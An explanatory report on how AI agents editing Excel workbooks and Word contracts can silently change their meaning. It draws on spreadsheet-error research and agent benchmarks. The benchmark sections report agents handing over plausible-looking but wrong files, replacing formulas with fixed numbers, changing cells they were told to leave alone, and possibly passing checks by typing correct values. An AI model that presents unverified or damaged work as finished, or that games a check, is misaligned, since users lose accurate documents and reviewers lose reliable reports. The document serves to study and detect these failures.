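# Detecting Changes of Meaning When AI Agents Edit Spreadsheets and Contracts

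## How an edit can change a document's meaning without looking wrong

Silent semantic corruption is an edit that changes what a document calculates or obliges without any visible sign of a fault. For example, a spreadsheet total may look plausible but leave out a row, or a contract may read normally after an edit has cut one party's maximum liability by three quarters. People have always made such mistakes, but the problem has become pressing for AI because agents (language models that carry out a task in several steps, with tools for reading and changing files) now edit workbooks and contracts directly. Earlier assistants mostly suggested text for a person to paste in. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, ran 19 models through long chains of editing tasks and found sparse but severe errors that "silently corrupt documents". The best models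 lost about a quarter of the content over twenty edits.

Reviewers can't rely on the size of an edit to judge its importance. In a recipe example from Laban and colleagues, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g alters one character and ruins the dish, while changing it to 0.2 kg alters more characters but leaves the amount the same. To score edits by their effect on meaning, the researchers wrote a separate program for each of 52 kinds of document. The one for recipes broke them down into ingredients, quantities and steps and compared those. General-purpose measures of similarity agreed only moderately with these specialised scores.

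The definition of silent corruption excludes many other problems that a reviewer would dislike. If an agent deletes a column and the summary sheet fills with #REF! errors, anyone who opens the file can see the problem. Clumsy wording and mismatched fonts waste time but don't change the calculations or obligations. An agent may also make a wrong choice and disclose it, for instance by using last year's growth rate and adding a note that this year's looked provisional. The forecast is then wrong, but the reader knows where to look and can overrule the choice. Without the note, the same edit is silent corruption. A note buried in a chat log that nobody forwards with the file is barely better than none. A requested change of meaning is not corruption, however small it looks on the page.

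### Where a workbook keeps its meaning

Most of a workbook's meaning is out of sight because cells contain formulas but display only their results. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes this logic as "hidden behind a grid of values". The paper also points out that programmers can keep code separate from the running application, but a spreadsheet is both, so an agent's decisions go directly into cells the user is responsible for. In a small first study, eight people used an agent that highlighted every cell it changed. Four still complained that they couldn't see the logic behind the new values. They could click each cell to read its formula, but this was impractical over a large range.

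An .xlsx file is a zip archive of XML text files. For a formula cell, the file holds the formula and its last calculated result, called the stored value. Excel normally recalculates as people work, so the two agree. Other software often doesn't calculate anything. If a program changes an input without recalculating, the stored value is out of date, but a preview pane or a script may still read it.

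When someone copies a formula, its relative references shift with it, so B2 becomes B3 one row down. Absolute references, which Excel writes with dollar signs ($B$2), stay the same. Copies of a formula with relative references therefore look different from row to row, but relative notation (R1C1) makes them identical by writing those references as distances from the formula's own cell. A workbook can also name a cell or block of cells, such as GrowthRate. Formulas that use a named range are easy to read, but redirecting the name to another cell can change all their results while their text stays the same. Hidden rows and sheets still calculate. An ordinary SUM includes hidden rows, and Excel's "very hidden" setting keeps a sheet out of the usual Unhide menu.

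A workbook with three sheets is enough to show how this goes wrong:

| Cell | Contents | Shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sales!B2:B13 | Twelve monthly sales figures | 10,000 each |
| Sales!B14 | =SUM(B2:B13) | 120,000 |
| Inputs!B1 | This year's growth rate | 5% |
| Inputs!B2 | Last year's growth rate | 4.8% |
| Summary!B1 | =Sales!B14*(1+Inputs!B1) | 126,000 |

This version is the baseline, the last version a responsible person approved, kept unaltered for comparison. Each of the following edits is made to the baseline separately, without the other edits.

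In "the frozen forecast", an agent tidying the Summary sheet replaces the formula in Summary!B1 with the number it currently shows, 126,000, which is known as hardcoding. No figure in the workbook changes, and the forecast is still correct. But if somebody later raises this year's growth rate to 6%, the forecast stays at 126,000 when it should change to 127,200. The meaning of a workbook therefore has to include what it would calculate from other inputs, and a check that compares only current figures will miss the change.

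In "The missed row", the agent is asked to add a late item of 8,000 below December. It inserts a row, which moves the total down to Sales!B15, but the total's formula still sums B2:B13, so it shows 120,000 instead of 128,000. Excel widens a range when a new row is inserted inside it, but row 14 is just past the end. (When a person types the new figure by hand, Excel sometimes extends the sum automatically, so experienced users may not expect the omission.) The forecast's reference updates to the total's new cell, but the forecast still shows 126,000 instead of 134,400.

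In "the wrong rate", the forecast uses Inputs!B2 instead of Inputs!B1 and shows 125,760. That is 240 too low, or about 0.2%, which few people would notice. The cell still contains a formula with the right structure, and its result updates properly when sales change. An agent can produce this error just by copying the formula down one row, if the reference to the total has dollar signs and the reference to the rate has none. The copy then uses Inputs!B2 and shows exactly this result.

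### Where a contract keeps its meaning

Like a spreadsheet, a contract has hidden dependencies. Its effect depends on the operative words that create a duty, a permission or a prohibition, such as "shall", "may", "not" and "unless", and on the sums and dates that go with them. A drafter can reword much of the surrounding prose without changing that effect. But the operative words are mostly short and common, and replacing one can reverse a clause's meaning while leaving it grammatical.

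A defined term is a capitalised word whose meaning the contract fixes in one place and uses in many. As with a named range, an edit to the definition affects every clause that uses the term. Clauses also refer to one another by number, and Word can store these cross-references either as typed text, such as "9.2", or as live fields, which look the same on the page. A live field holds an instruction to fetch a marked clause's number, along with the last number fetched. If the clause moves and its number changes, typed text stays wrong unless someone corrects it, while a live field shows the old number until a person or program updates the fields. Word often generates the clause numbers automatically from the numbering settings, so inserting one clause can renumber everything after it without changing the wording of those later clauses.

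The .docx file is another zip archive of XML. If tracking is on, the editing program records each insertion or deletion in the file as a tracked change, with an author and normally a date. Deleted words stay in the file, marked as deleted, until somebody accepts the deletion. A page without markup may be one that nobody touched or one that somebody edited with tracking off.

The example contract is a services agreement with four statements of work (orders for individual projects), each priced at 300,000. Clause 1 defines "Fees" as all sums payable under the agreement. Clause 9.2 caps the supplier's liability at "the Fees", so the cap is 1,200,000. Again, four edits each start from this baseline.

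"The narrowed definition" changes clause 1 so that "Fees" means the sums payable under the relevant statement of work, which looks like a clarification. But if one project fails and costs the customer 900,000, the customer could recover all of it under the baseline and only 300,000 after the edit. A busy reviewer might go straight to the liability clause, 9.2, and find it unchanged.

A typed cross-reference can become stale when clauses are renumbered. Suppose clause 6.3 lifts the cap for breaches of confidentiality by saying "the limit in clause 9.2 does not apply". An agent then inserts a new clause 9 on insurance, which moves the cap to 10.2. Clause 6.3 still refers to 9.2, which is now a sub-clause on insurance cover. If that sub-clause also contains a limit, the sentence still makes sense. A court might well read the reference as the parties meant it, but someone would first have to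 pay to argue the point.

In "The softened duty", an agent changes "shall" to "may" in the sentence "The Supplier shall report any security breach within 24 hours". The agent tracks this change along with forty minor edits around it, such as changes to commas and capitals and the replacement of "prior to" with "before". The markup shows that a word changed but not that this change matters more than the others, so the edit does not look wrong even though nothing is concealed.

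An untracked deletion can reverse a clause by removing one word, and it leaves no markup. If "The Supplier may not assign this Agreement without the Customer's consent" loses its "not", the clause permits what it used to forbid. The new sentence is good English and would be a normal term in some other contract.

### Three ways for an agent to make an edit

The way an agent writes its changes to the file partly determines which of these accidents are likely. The crudest method is for the model to read the document and reproduce all of it with the change included. Laban and colleagues had models work this way in their main experiment. To add one sentence to a thirty-page contract, the model must also reproduce every other sentence exactly, and it can drop a "not" from any of them. The new text then replaces the old, with no markup to review unless the harness (the software around a model that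 gives it tools, files and a working loop) turns the differences into tracked changes.

An agent can instead write and run a short program that opens the file and changes particular cells or paragraphs. In principle the rest of the file stays the same, but much depends on the software library the program uses. The Python library openpyxl, a common choice for .xlsx files, can load a workbook with either its formulas or their stored values. A script that loads the values and saves the workbook under the same name replaces every formula with its stored value. The library also doesn't recalculate formulas, and it doesn't update their references when it inserts a row.

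An agent may also not use a code tool even when it has one. Laban and colleagues gave four models a basic harness with tools for reading and writing files and running code. The models wrote files more often than they ran code, although the share of code execution rose from 10% for GPT 4.1 to 45% for the newer GPT 5.4. The study used only plain-text documents and left out tasks that a short program could finish by itself. An .xlsx file can't be typed out as plain text, so agents probably rely more on code to edit one.

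The remaining way is to call the application's own commands, the same ones a person's clicks trigger, such as inserting a row, setting a formula or replacing a passage. Excel then adjusts references and recalculates, and Word keeps the numbering in order and records changes if tracking is on. This should produce far fewer broken files, but not necessarily fewer silent errors. In the example of the missed row, if a script inserts the row with openpyxl, the forecast still reads Sales!B14, which now holds the late item of 8,000, and on recalculation it drops to an obviously wrong 8,400. If the agent uses Excel's own command, Excel redirects the forecast to the moved total and the sheet shows a believable 126,000, which makes the error harder to notice. Excel also allows the agent to type 126,000 over a formula, since that is a valid command.

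### Word and Excel agents in late 2026

Microsoft builds its Copilot assistant into Excel and Word. *Get started with Copilot in Excel* says that Copilot opens in edit mode by default and changes the workbook through Excel's built-in features. Users can instead choose a plan mode, in which they confirm the approach first, or a chat-only mode. According to *What is Copilot in Excel?*, editing runs on a choice of Claude models from Anthropic and GPT models from OpenAI, and works only when Excel's calculation setting is Automatic. That setting should keep stored values consistent with their formulas. Copilot in Word also opens with editing switched on, and *Welcome to Copilot in Word* says that users see a preview before any change to a shared document.

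Older names are still in use. Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word* says the editing feature was formerly called "Agent Mode". Topedia Blog's *Retirement of the Word, Excel, and PowerPoint Agents in Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft is withdrawing its separate Word and Excel agents by the end of December 2026 because Copilot Chat now edits documents directly. For contracts, Microsoft began a US preview of a Legal Agent for Word in April, announced in its *MC1296877* (2026). The agent compares clauses with a firm's own playbook and proposes edits as tracked changes.

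Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether Copilot can turn on Track Changes in Word. Microsoft states on its support page for editing in Word that Copilot respects Track Changes when it is on but cannot turn it on or off. But in April, Microsoft announced in *Copilot in Word* (Hendrich, 2026) that users could turn tracking on from Copilot, a feature then in preview, and in *MC1384426* (2026) it gave early June as the date for general availability of the tracked-change features. The support page is probably out of date. Either way, a reviewer who receives a contract showing no tracked changes should find out whether tracking was on when the agent edited it.

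Anthropic's own add-ins, Claude for Excel and Claude for Word, are generally available on its paid plans. The Word add-in records its edits as tracked changes when the user turns on that mode, and Anthropic says the add-in can recognise defined terms and cross-references. The Excel add-in warns before it overwrites existing data, so a user who reads the warning might catch the frozen forecast. The warning would do little to help a user find a wrong reference in a new formula. Anthropic advises against using the Excel add-in for audit-critical calculations without verification.

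OpenAI's add-ins put ChatGPT in a sidebar in Excel and Word. An Excel user can also work through Codex, OpenAI's agent in the ChatGPT desktop app, which operates on the open workbook and can also use code and local files. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* cautions that direct control of Excel may not be used for every request, so a reviewer can't tell from the product's name how a given edit reached the file. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Word* warns that ChatGPT can "change content you intended to keep".

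## What spreadsheet research found about how errors arise

People overwrote formulas and missed rows long before AI agents did, and researchers have studied such errors since the 1980s. Much of their work has gone through the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group (EuSpRIG). According to *Stop That Subversive Spreadsheet!* (Chadwick, 2007), researchers at two British universities founded the group in March 1999 with HM Customs & Excise, then the UK's VAT authority. The tax auditors had reason to join because they kept finding mistakes in the spreadsheets businesses used to calculate their VAT.

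EuSpRIG also keeps a public list of spreadsheet "horror stories". In *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, Thorne and Collins (2026) cleaned up the list and sorted 121 incidents from 1995 to 2026 by what went wrong. Ordinary mistakes account for 71 of them: 35 wrong formulas, 19 wrong entries and 17 cases where somebody damaged data while moving or sorting it. Another 12 involved hidden or embedded data, and 8 of those date from 2020 or later. The list doesn't show how common errors are, because it includes only those that somebody found, traced to a spreadsheet and reported publicly.

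### How researchers classify errors

The best-known classification dates from 1996, when Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii and Richard Halverson divided errors into quantitative and qualitative ones. A quantitative error makes at least one final figure wrong now. A qualitative error leaves today's figures right but makes a wrong figure more likely later. They then split quantitative errors into three kinds:

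- Mechanical errors are slips, such as mistyping a number or pointing to the wrong cell.
- Logic errors are formulas that use the wrong method or express the right one incorrectly.
- Omissions are things that belong in the model but aren't there.

The frozen forecast, where a number has replaced a formula, is a qualitative error until someone changes an input. In *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, Panko (2008) admits that the original scheme overlooked this case, probably because he and Halverson had studied people building spreadsheets, not using them. He had already described it in *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000), which cites a survey that found numbers typed over formulas in about 30% of an Australian mining company's spreadsheets. That figure is doubtful because *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008)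 cites what appears to be the same survey as finding errors of any kind in about 30%. Hardcoding can still be expensive. Thorne and Collins include the case of a South African pension fund that reportedly overpaid departing members for several years because of a hardcoding error in an actuary's spreadsheets.

The wrong rate and the missed row are both quantitative errors, but it's harder to say which kind. If the agent copied the formula down a row and the reference slid to last year's rate, the wrong rate is a mechanical error. If the agent decided that last year's rate was the right one, it's a logic error. The resulting formula is the same in both cases. Powell and colleagues object to the whole scheme on these grounds, since an auditor sees only finished cells and usually can't tell what caused them. The missed row is ambiguous too, because the late item is on the sheet but outside the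 total's range. Thorne and Collins describe this type of fault as an omission in one passage and as a logic error in another.

The distinctions still help a reviewer, because different kinds of error leave different evidence. A pointing error leaves a formula to inspect, but a true omission leaves no cell, so the reviewer needs to compare the file with the original request. People also miss omissions more often. Panko describes a 1984 experiment in which the psychologist Carl Allwood watched students solve mathematical problems. The students caught 83% of their slips in carrying out a calculation but none of the steps they had skipped. Skipped steps were 9% of the errors they made and 29% of the errors left at the end.

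### How often formulas are wrong

The most controlled evidence comes from experiments in which people build a spreadsheet from a written problem with a known answer. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, Panko (2016) averages 14 such studies, with 967 people working alone, and finds a cell error rate of 3.9%. He counts each error once, in the cell where it arose, even if it is copied to other cells or makes later results wrong.

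Error rates vary a good deal around the average. Participants got about 2% of cells wrong on a deliberately easy exercise about building walls, and about 5% on harder ones. Some studies counted only formula cells, and others included more cells. Most participants were undergraduates, although it isn't clear how much this matters. On the wall exercise, MBA students with long spreadsheet experience had an error rate of 1.1%, against 2.2% for undergraduates. Panko found no significant difference, but the experienced group had only 17 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. In his 2016 paper, he accepts that inexperienced people often make about twice as many errors as experienced ones.

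Field audits examine spreadsheets that organisations use. Five of these audits show that results depend heavily on what the auditors counted. Ray Butler of HM Customs & Excise ran two, the accounting firms Coopers & Lybrand and KPMG ran one each, and Lawrence and Lee reported the fifth, on project-finance models that a consultancy had reviewed.

| Audit | Spreadsheets | Share with errors | What counted |
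|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1992 | 273 | 11% | Errors that required more tax |
| Coopers & Lybrand | 23 | 91% | Results off by at least 5% |
| KPMG | 22 | 91% | "Major" errors |
| Butler, 2000 | 7 | 86% | Errors that required more tax |
| Lawrence and Lee | 30 | 100% | Issues raised on a first version |

Panko leaves out the older audits because he thinks their methods missed most errors. He pools the last four rows with two very small studies, for a total of 85 spreadsheets, of which 94% had errors. The same percentage appears in a 2024 news report, *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors*, about research led by Pak-Lok Poon.

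I would treat it as a statement about those 85 files and nothing wider.

Powell and colleagues examined an earlier version of the compilation, which also gave an average cell error rate of 5.2%, and judged neither average reliable. Three of the seven sources were unpublished, and most of the seven gave little detail on what counted as an error or how the auditors looked for errors. Lawrence and Lee's models made up 70% of the sample for the 5.2% figure, but their auditors had raised "issues", which were not necessarily errors, with 6.9% of the formulas in the first versions. The developers then revised the models six times on average.

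In an audit of three large workbooks at one industrial firm, the error rate depended heavily on what counted as an error. The auditors marked 1,832 of 60,446 cells (about 3%) as wrong, but only 241 of those, or about 0.4% of all cells, contained quantitative errors. The rate also ranged from 0.08% in one workbook to 6.7% in another.

Auditors also miss errors, which lowers the published rates. Powell, Baker and Lawson later audited 50 working spreadsheets themselves, and *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) notes that their inspectors spent only 3.25 hours on each. The evidence is thin, but an error rate between 0.4% and 2.5% seems plausible for formulas in finished workbooks. Far fewer workbooks contain a serious error than contain any error at all. Professional auditors told Panko that about 5% of workbooks had serious errors.

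### From one formula to the final figure

Small rates matter because a final figure often depends on many formulas. Suppose each formula has a probability p of being wrong and the figure depends on n of them. One formula is right with probability 1 − p. If errors occur independently, all n are right with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one is wrong is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 100, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) gives the same value. With p = 3.9% and n = 20, the chance is 1 − 0.961^20, or 55%. The example workbook has only two formulas behind its forecast, so even at p = 3.9% the chance is below 8%.

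Here n is the number of what Panko calls root formulas, those somebody wrote rather than copied from a neighbouring cell. The result is the chance of a wrong final figure only if every error affects that figure. In practice, two errors can cancel out, or an error can sit in a branch of an IF formula that the current inputs don't use.

Errors are not independent when they share a cause. Suppose the 100 formulas with a 1% error rate fall into ten groups of ten, and one misunderstanding makes a whole group wrong. The probability of any error then drops from 63% to just under 10%, because there are only ten separate chances to go wrong. The expected number of wrong formulas is still one, but they occur in groups of ten. Differences between workbooks have a similar effect. If half of all workbooks had an error rate of 2% and the other half had no errors, 43% of workbooks with 100 formulas would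 contain an error, although the average rate would still be 1%. Anyone who assumes independent errors at the average rate will therefore probably overestimate how many workbooks contain errors and underestimate how many errors those workbooks contain.

### Four documented cases

In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published averages suggesting that growth falls sharply once public debt passes 90% of GDP. Their spreadsheet averaged rows 30 to 44 when the data ran to row 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. This is the same kind of error as missing one row, but with five rows missed. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, couldn't reproduce the averages from the published data. They found the error only when Reinhart and Rogoff sent them the working spreadsheet, three years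 after publishing the averages.

Reinhart and Rogoff (2013), in *Errata*, confirmed the omission and put its effect at 0.3 percentage points on average post-war growth in the high-debt group. The range error became famous, but it explains little of the dispute. Herndon and colleagues calculated growth of 2.2% where the original had −0.1%, mainly because they included years that the original left out and weighted the countries differently. Rogoff (2013) acknowledged the coding error but accused the critics of misrepresentation. In Reinhart and Rogoff's corrected table, average post-war growth in the high-debt group is either 1.0% or 2.0%, depending on the growth series used for New Zealand, so that choice of source mattered more than the omission of five countries.

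JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives in 2012. According to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), the bank's own report found an arithmetic error in the spreadsheet that calculated Value at Risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose. A formula divided by the sum of two rates where the modeller meant to divide by their average, which halved the result. For rates of 100 and 104, dividing the change of 4 by the average gives 3.9%, while dividing it by the sum gives 2.0%. The wrong percentage is still believable and moves in the right direction when the inputs change. The error didn't cause the trades, but it made the position look safer. Thorne and Collins note that the bank had approved the model under pressure and that staff maintained it by copying and pasting.

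In 2003 the Canadian power company TransAlta lost $24 million because an employee's cut-and-paste mistake misaligned its bids for power contracts. Each number was correct, but prices were beside the wrong contracts, and the bids were binding. A check on the column total would have missed the error, because moving prices between rows doesn't change their sum. In 2026 the same kind of fault, a single shifted row in a funding spreadsheet, caused Sutter County in California to receive about $105 million of state education money instead of $25 million. The county noticed the excess and returned it.

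Hidden rows can cause harm even when every calculation is correct. In 2022 someone at the UK Ministry of Defence shared a spreadsheet without noticing that its hidden rows held details of about 18,700 Afghan applicants. The government later ran a covert resettlement programme for people it judged to be in danger. An agent could make a related mistake because a script that reads a worksheet normally gets the hidden rows along with the visible ones. Unless the script checks which rows are hidden, the agent may copy hidden ones into a summary or contract schedule that the user believes contains only what was on screen.

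### What carries over to agents

A formula whose range stops short omits the same rows whether a person or an agent wrote it, so the mechanisms in these cases apply directly to agents. People's error rates are not a direct guide to agents' rates, because the 3.9% average comes from people building small models from scratch, and Panko attributes human error rates to the limits of human attention and memory. Estimating agents' error rates requires separate measurements on editing tasks.

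Thorne and Collins expect AI to make fewer small slips than people, such as mistyped syntax, but to repeat its mistakes consistently, so a wrong formula may be wrong everywhere it appears. This is a prediction, not a result from their 121 cases. If it's right, the common method of looking for a formula that differs from its neighbours will find fewer of these errors, because a whole column may contain the same wrong formula.

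An agent that makes fewer errors per formula than a person can still be as likely to introduce an error if it writes more formulas. A person with a 1% error rate who writes 100 formulas has about a 63% chance of making at least one error. An agent with a tenth of that error rate has about the same chance if it writes 1,000. If the original spreadsheet was sound, a reviewer can count only the formulas the agent wrote or altered and those whose references shifted. Asking for narrow edits keeps that number small.

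People make more mistakes when they rush, but an agent that finishes in a minute isn't necessarily rushing. Its speed is a problem because checking doesn't get faster at the same rate. Powell's inspectors spent 3.25 hours per workbook. At that rate, one person could check about a dozen workbooks in a week, and an agent might edit that many in a morning.

Finally, a reviewer can ask a colleague what a formula was for. Panko's *Improving Methodology in Spreadsheet Error Research* recommends that inspectors get a thorough explanation of a spreadsheet's logic before they start, because it isn't clear from the file alone. Organisations lose this knowledge when people leave. In 2026 the Hobart Cup horse race was about 37 metres short because the spreadsheet of starting positions needed a manual correction and the staff who knew this had left. With an agent, the loss can happen as soon as the session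 ends. If someone later asks why the forecast uses last year's rate, a new session without the earlier log can only infer a likely reason from the file, which may not be the actual one. A reviewer should therefore get the agent's reasons in writing at the time of the edit.

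## How often AI agents damage the documents they edit

Human cell error rates measure the share of formulas people get wrong, but researchers seldom measure agents this way. Their benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) mostly count how many whole tasks an agent gets right. A failed task might contain an obvious problem, such as a missing file, or one that is easy to miss, such as a wrong reference. A reviewer would rather know what share of finished-looking edits contain a silent error, but none of the benchmarks below reports that number, so their scores need some interpretation.

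### Twenty edits without a review

DELEGATE-52, a benchmark by Laban and colleagues, pairs each editing task with its reverse, so it can measure damage without a prepared correct answer for every task. In an accounting example, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by expense category. Then, in a fresh session, it merges those files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference in content counts as damage.

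The main experiment chains ten of these round trips, or twenty edits, each starting from the previous edit's output. The researchers assembled 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields. The documents to edit are short, at 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but the model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the edits don't require. After each round trip, the scoring program for that kind of document compares the result with the original.

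These are the results for the three strongest of the 19 models:

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a critical failure by edit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55% |

The final scores average about 75%, which gives the headline loss of 25%. Across all 19 models, the average loss was about 50%.

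About 80% of the total loss came from critical failures, which are round trips in which the score falls by at least 10 points. In many other round trips, the models reproduced the document almost perfectly. The stronger models made about as many small errors as the weaker ones, but their critical failures came later and less often.

A short trial is therefore a poor way to decide whether an agent is safe to use. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure in 6.5% of first round trips. At that rate, someone who tried five separate round trips would have a 71% chance of seeing no critical failure (0.935^5).

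Weaker models did most of their damage by deleting content, while the strongest did most of theirs by altering it incorrectly. Counting rows or clauses before and after an edit will therefore catch less of a strong model's damage.

Python code was damaged least, with 17 of the 19 models still scoring at least 98% after twenty edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored that high in only 11 of the 52 fields, and earnings statements were among the harder documents. In an analysis of GPT 5.2's results, tasks that restructured a whole document, such as splitting and merging, did more damage than local edits.

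GPT 5.4 also did worse on longer documents, with a final score of 91% at about 1,000 tokens and 60% at about 10,000. A thirty-page contract would normally be longer than 10,000 tokens. Removing the irrelevant files raised the model's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%, which is a good reason to give an agent only the files it needs.

When the basic harness gave them tools, the four GPT models tested lost another 6 points on average, and GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. Using the tools made the models read two to five times as much text, which may explain some of the drop. The researchers describe their harness as far from state of the art, so this result doesn't show that a well-designed one would fail.

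None of the general-purpose similarity measures, which included asking GPT 5.4 to judge how similar two versions were, explained more than 25% of the variance in the specialised scores.

### What the 25% loss means

The 25% is the average loss of score after twenty edits with nobody checking in between. It is not the chance that an edit goes wrong or the share of words that are wrong. If every edit caused the same proportional loss, each would lower the remaining score by about 1.4%, because 0.986^20 is about 0.75. But most of the loss came from a few bad rounds, so 1.4% doesn't describe a typical edit.

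Some features of the test make the result look worse than it would in ordinary office work. Many of the tasks reorganise the whole document, whereas a user might only want one paragraph changed. Each round trip also consists of two edits, so the model has twice as many chances to make a mistake as it would in a single edit. But the test can also miss failures, because a model that ignored both instructions would return the original document and score 100%. The researchers checked that models were attempting the edits, but the score measures only how much of the document survived the round trip, not whether the requested changes were made well.

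In a later clarification, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the researchers describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and say it doesn't measure task success or what users experience. They report a loss of 19–34% among strong models, with less than 1% on average for Python. The upper end matches Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.2, which both finished at about 66%.

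The clarification doesn't withdraw any results. Its main defence of current products is that they can use verification loops and specialised tools to reduce the damage. This is plausible, but the researchers give no measurements of how much this helps.

### Native Office files

DELEGATE-52 contains only plain-text documents, while *DOCOPS* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) has agents edit Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files. The researchers based its 210 tasks on requests from online communities and published workflows, and built small artificial files for them. The tasks range from a single edit to long jobs that combine several documents.

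Each task comes with a verifier, a program that opens the finished file and tests it. The verifier checks for required wording and for working structure, such as formulas that calculate. It also checks that particular items outside the request, such as other worksheets or protected styles, were preserved. This is much stricter than inspecting the page by eye, but an agent could still pass after damaging something the verifier doesn't check.

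GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 67.1%, in Codex with "skills", which are written instructions for handling each file type. It scored 64.8% without them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 55.2% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The harness had a large effect on the pass rate. GPT-5.5 passed only 13.8% of tasks when it had to use a fixed set of document commands and couldn't run its own code. The researchers wrote those commands themselves, so the low score is weak evidence of how well agents perform with Excel's or Word's built-in commands.

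Excel had the highest pass rate of the four formats on single edits but the lowest on long jobs within one file, where its rate fell to 5.8%, compared with 12.9% for PowerPoint, 20.3% for Word and 23.3% for PDF. Jiang and colleagues attribute Excel's fall to the links between formulas, references and sheets, which can spread one local mistake through a workbook. The 5.8% is an average over 12 models in several harnesses, and many of those models were much weaker than GPT-5.5, so it isn't an estimate of how well the best agent would do.

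The researchers sorted the failures into three types:

- **Losing track of the document.** The agent makes each local edit but loses sight of the whole. In one PDF task, it edited individual pages and left outdated or misplaced ones in the final file.
- **Accepting a plausible result.** The agent doesn't check whether the file works as required. One spreadsheet contained believable fixed numbers where the task needed formulas, which is the same fault as in the frozen forecast.
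- **Destructive editing.** The agent breaks formulas, heading levels, validation rules or native tables while making the requested change.

The most common type of failure was accepting a plausible result, which is the type closest to silent corruption. But the best agent's 33% failure rate also includes crashes, time-outs and missing files, most of which a user would notice, so it doesn't measure how often the agent silently damages a document.

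Jiang and colleagues also tested the verifiers. A doctoral student with experience of document operations examined 128 of their decisions and agreed with 122. Of the other six, three were files the verifiers should have failed and three were files they should have passed. The researchers then made 180 damaged copies of 36 outputs that had passed, and the verifiers caught 174 (97%). Some of the damage was easy to detect, such as missing and corrupt files, so the detection rate for subtle changes may be lower.

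### Business workbooks

*SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* (2026) uses larger and more realistic workbooks. Finance professionals built its 321 tasks from company filings and other business data. On average, a workbook has about 12 sheets and the agent has to change 594 cells. In template tasks, the agent must complete a fairly simple sheet, and in financial modelling tasks it must fill in linked calculations across many sheets. In debugging tasks, it must find and repair planted errors without being told what or where they are. The remaining tasks require charts and pivot tables.

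The table gives the share of tasks in which every cell of the finished workbook matched the experts' version. For charts, it gives the average share of the experts' criteria that the result met.

| Type of task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 52.6% | 35.1% | 28.9% |
| Financial modelling | 34.0% | 33.0% | 31.0% |
| Debugging | 12.0% | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| Charts and pivot tables | 62.5% | 45.8% | 41.7% |

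In the financial modelling tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly edited 89.7% of the cells it had to change, but only 34% of the workbooks were entirely correct. An average modelling task requires changes to about 1,165 cells, so at that rate roughly 120 would be wrong. A reviewer who spot-checks ten of the changed cells might easily miss all the errors.

These errors can be convincing. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to fill in missing cells in a model of a bank, it wrote textbook formulas, such as book value per share as total equity divided by shares outstanding. The definitions were correct, but the references didn't match the rows where this workbook kept its figures, and only 4.1% of the target cells were right. The wrong rate in the example workbook is a small version of this error.

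A whole-workbook score also counts changes to cells that the agent should have left alone. The models had instructions not to alter existing values unless the task required it, but the published scores don't separate unrequested changes from missing or incorrect ones, so they don't measure how often agents broke this rule. Exact matching may also reject some valid solutions. But the cell-by-cell score compares calculated values, so an agent could apparently get credit for typing in the right number instead of writing a formula.

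In the debugging tests, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected about half of the affected cells but completely repaired only 12 of the 100 workbooks, so asking an agent to fix whatever is wrong with a workbook is likely to leave errors behind. It did best on wrong plus and minus signs, correcting 87% of the cells, compared with 57% for mix-ups between relative and absolute references and 40% for fixed numbers inside formulas. Visible errors such as #REF! can be difficult to trace to their cause, and they were the hardest to repair, with no model correcting more than about 22% of the cells.

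The researchers also had people run four commercial tools by hand on 30 of the harder tasks, split equally between modelling, debugging and charts. Claude for Excel did best, with 15.4%, ahead of ChatGPT for Excel, Kimi Sheet and GLM in Excel. None of the four scored higher than the models did in the researchers' own harness. With only 30 tasks, a score of 15.4% is compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 32%, so the comparison is too small to rank the products. However, the results give no sign that using an add-in solves the problem.

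*Understanding and Evaluating Trust in Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2024), a paper from the annual conference of the spreadsheet-risk group EuSpRIG, proposes judging an AI-written formula by its transparency and dependability. A formula is transparent if a person can follow and inspect it, and dependable if the tool gives accurate and consistent answers. These criteria are sensible, but they don't provide an error rate.

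### Newer models in Word

The most recent results are from November 2026, when *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on 642 Word tasks, most of them a single operation such as making a word bold or adding labels to a chart. Claude Code with Opus 5 completed 87.1% of the tasks correctly, Codex with GPT-5.6 completed 66.7%, and OpenCode with Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 56.5%. By December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released stronger models, so none of the figures in this section describes the best agents now available.

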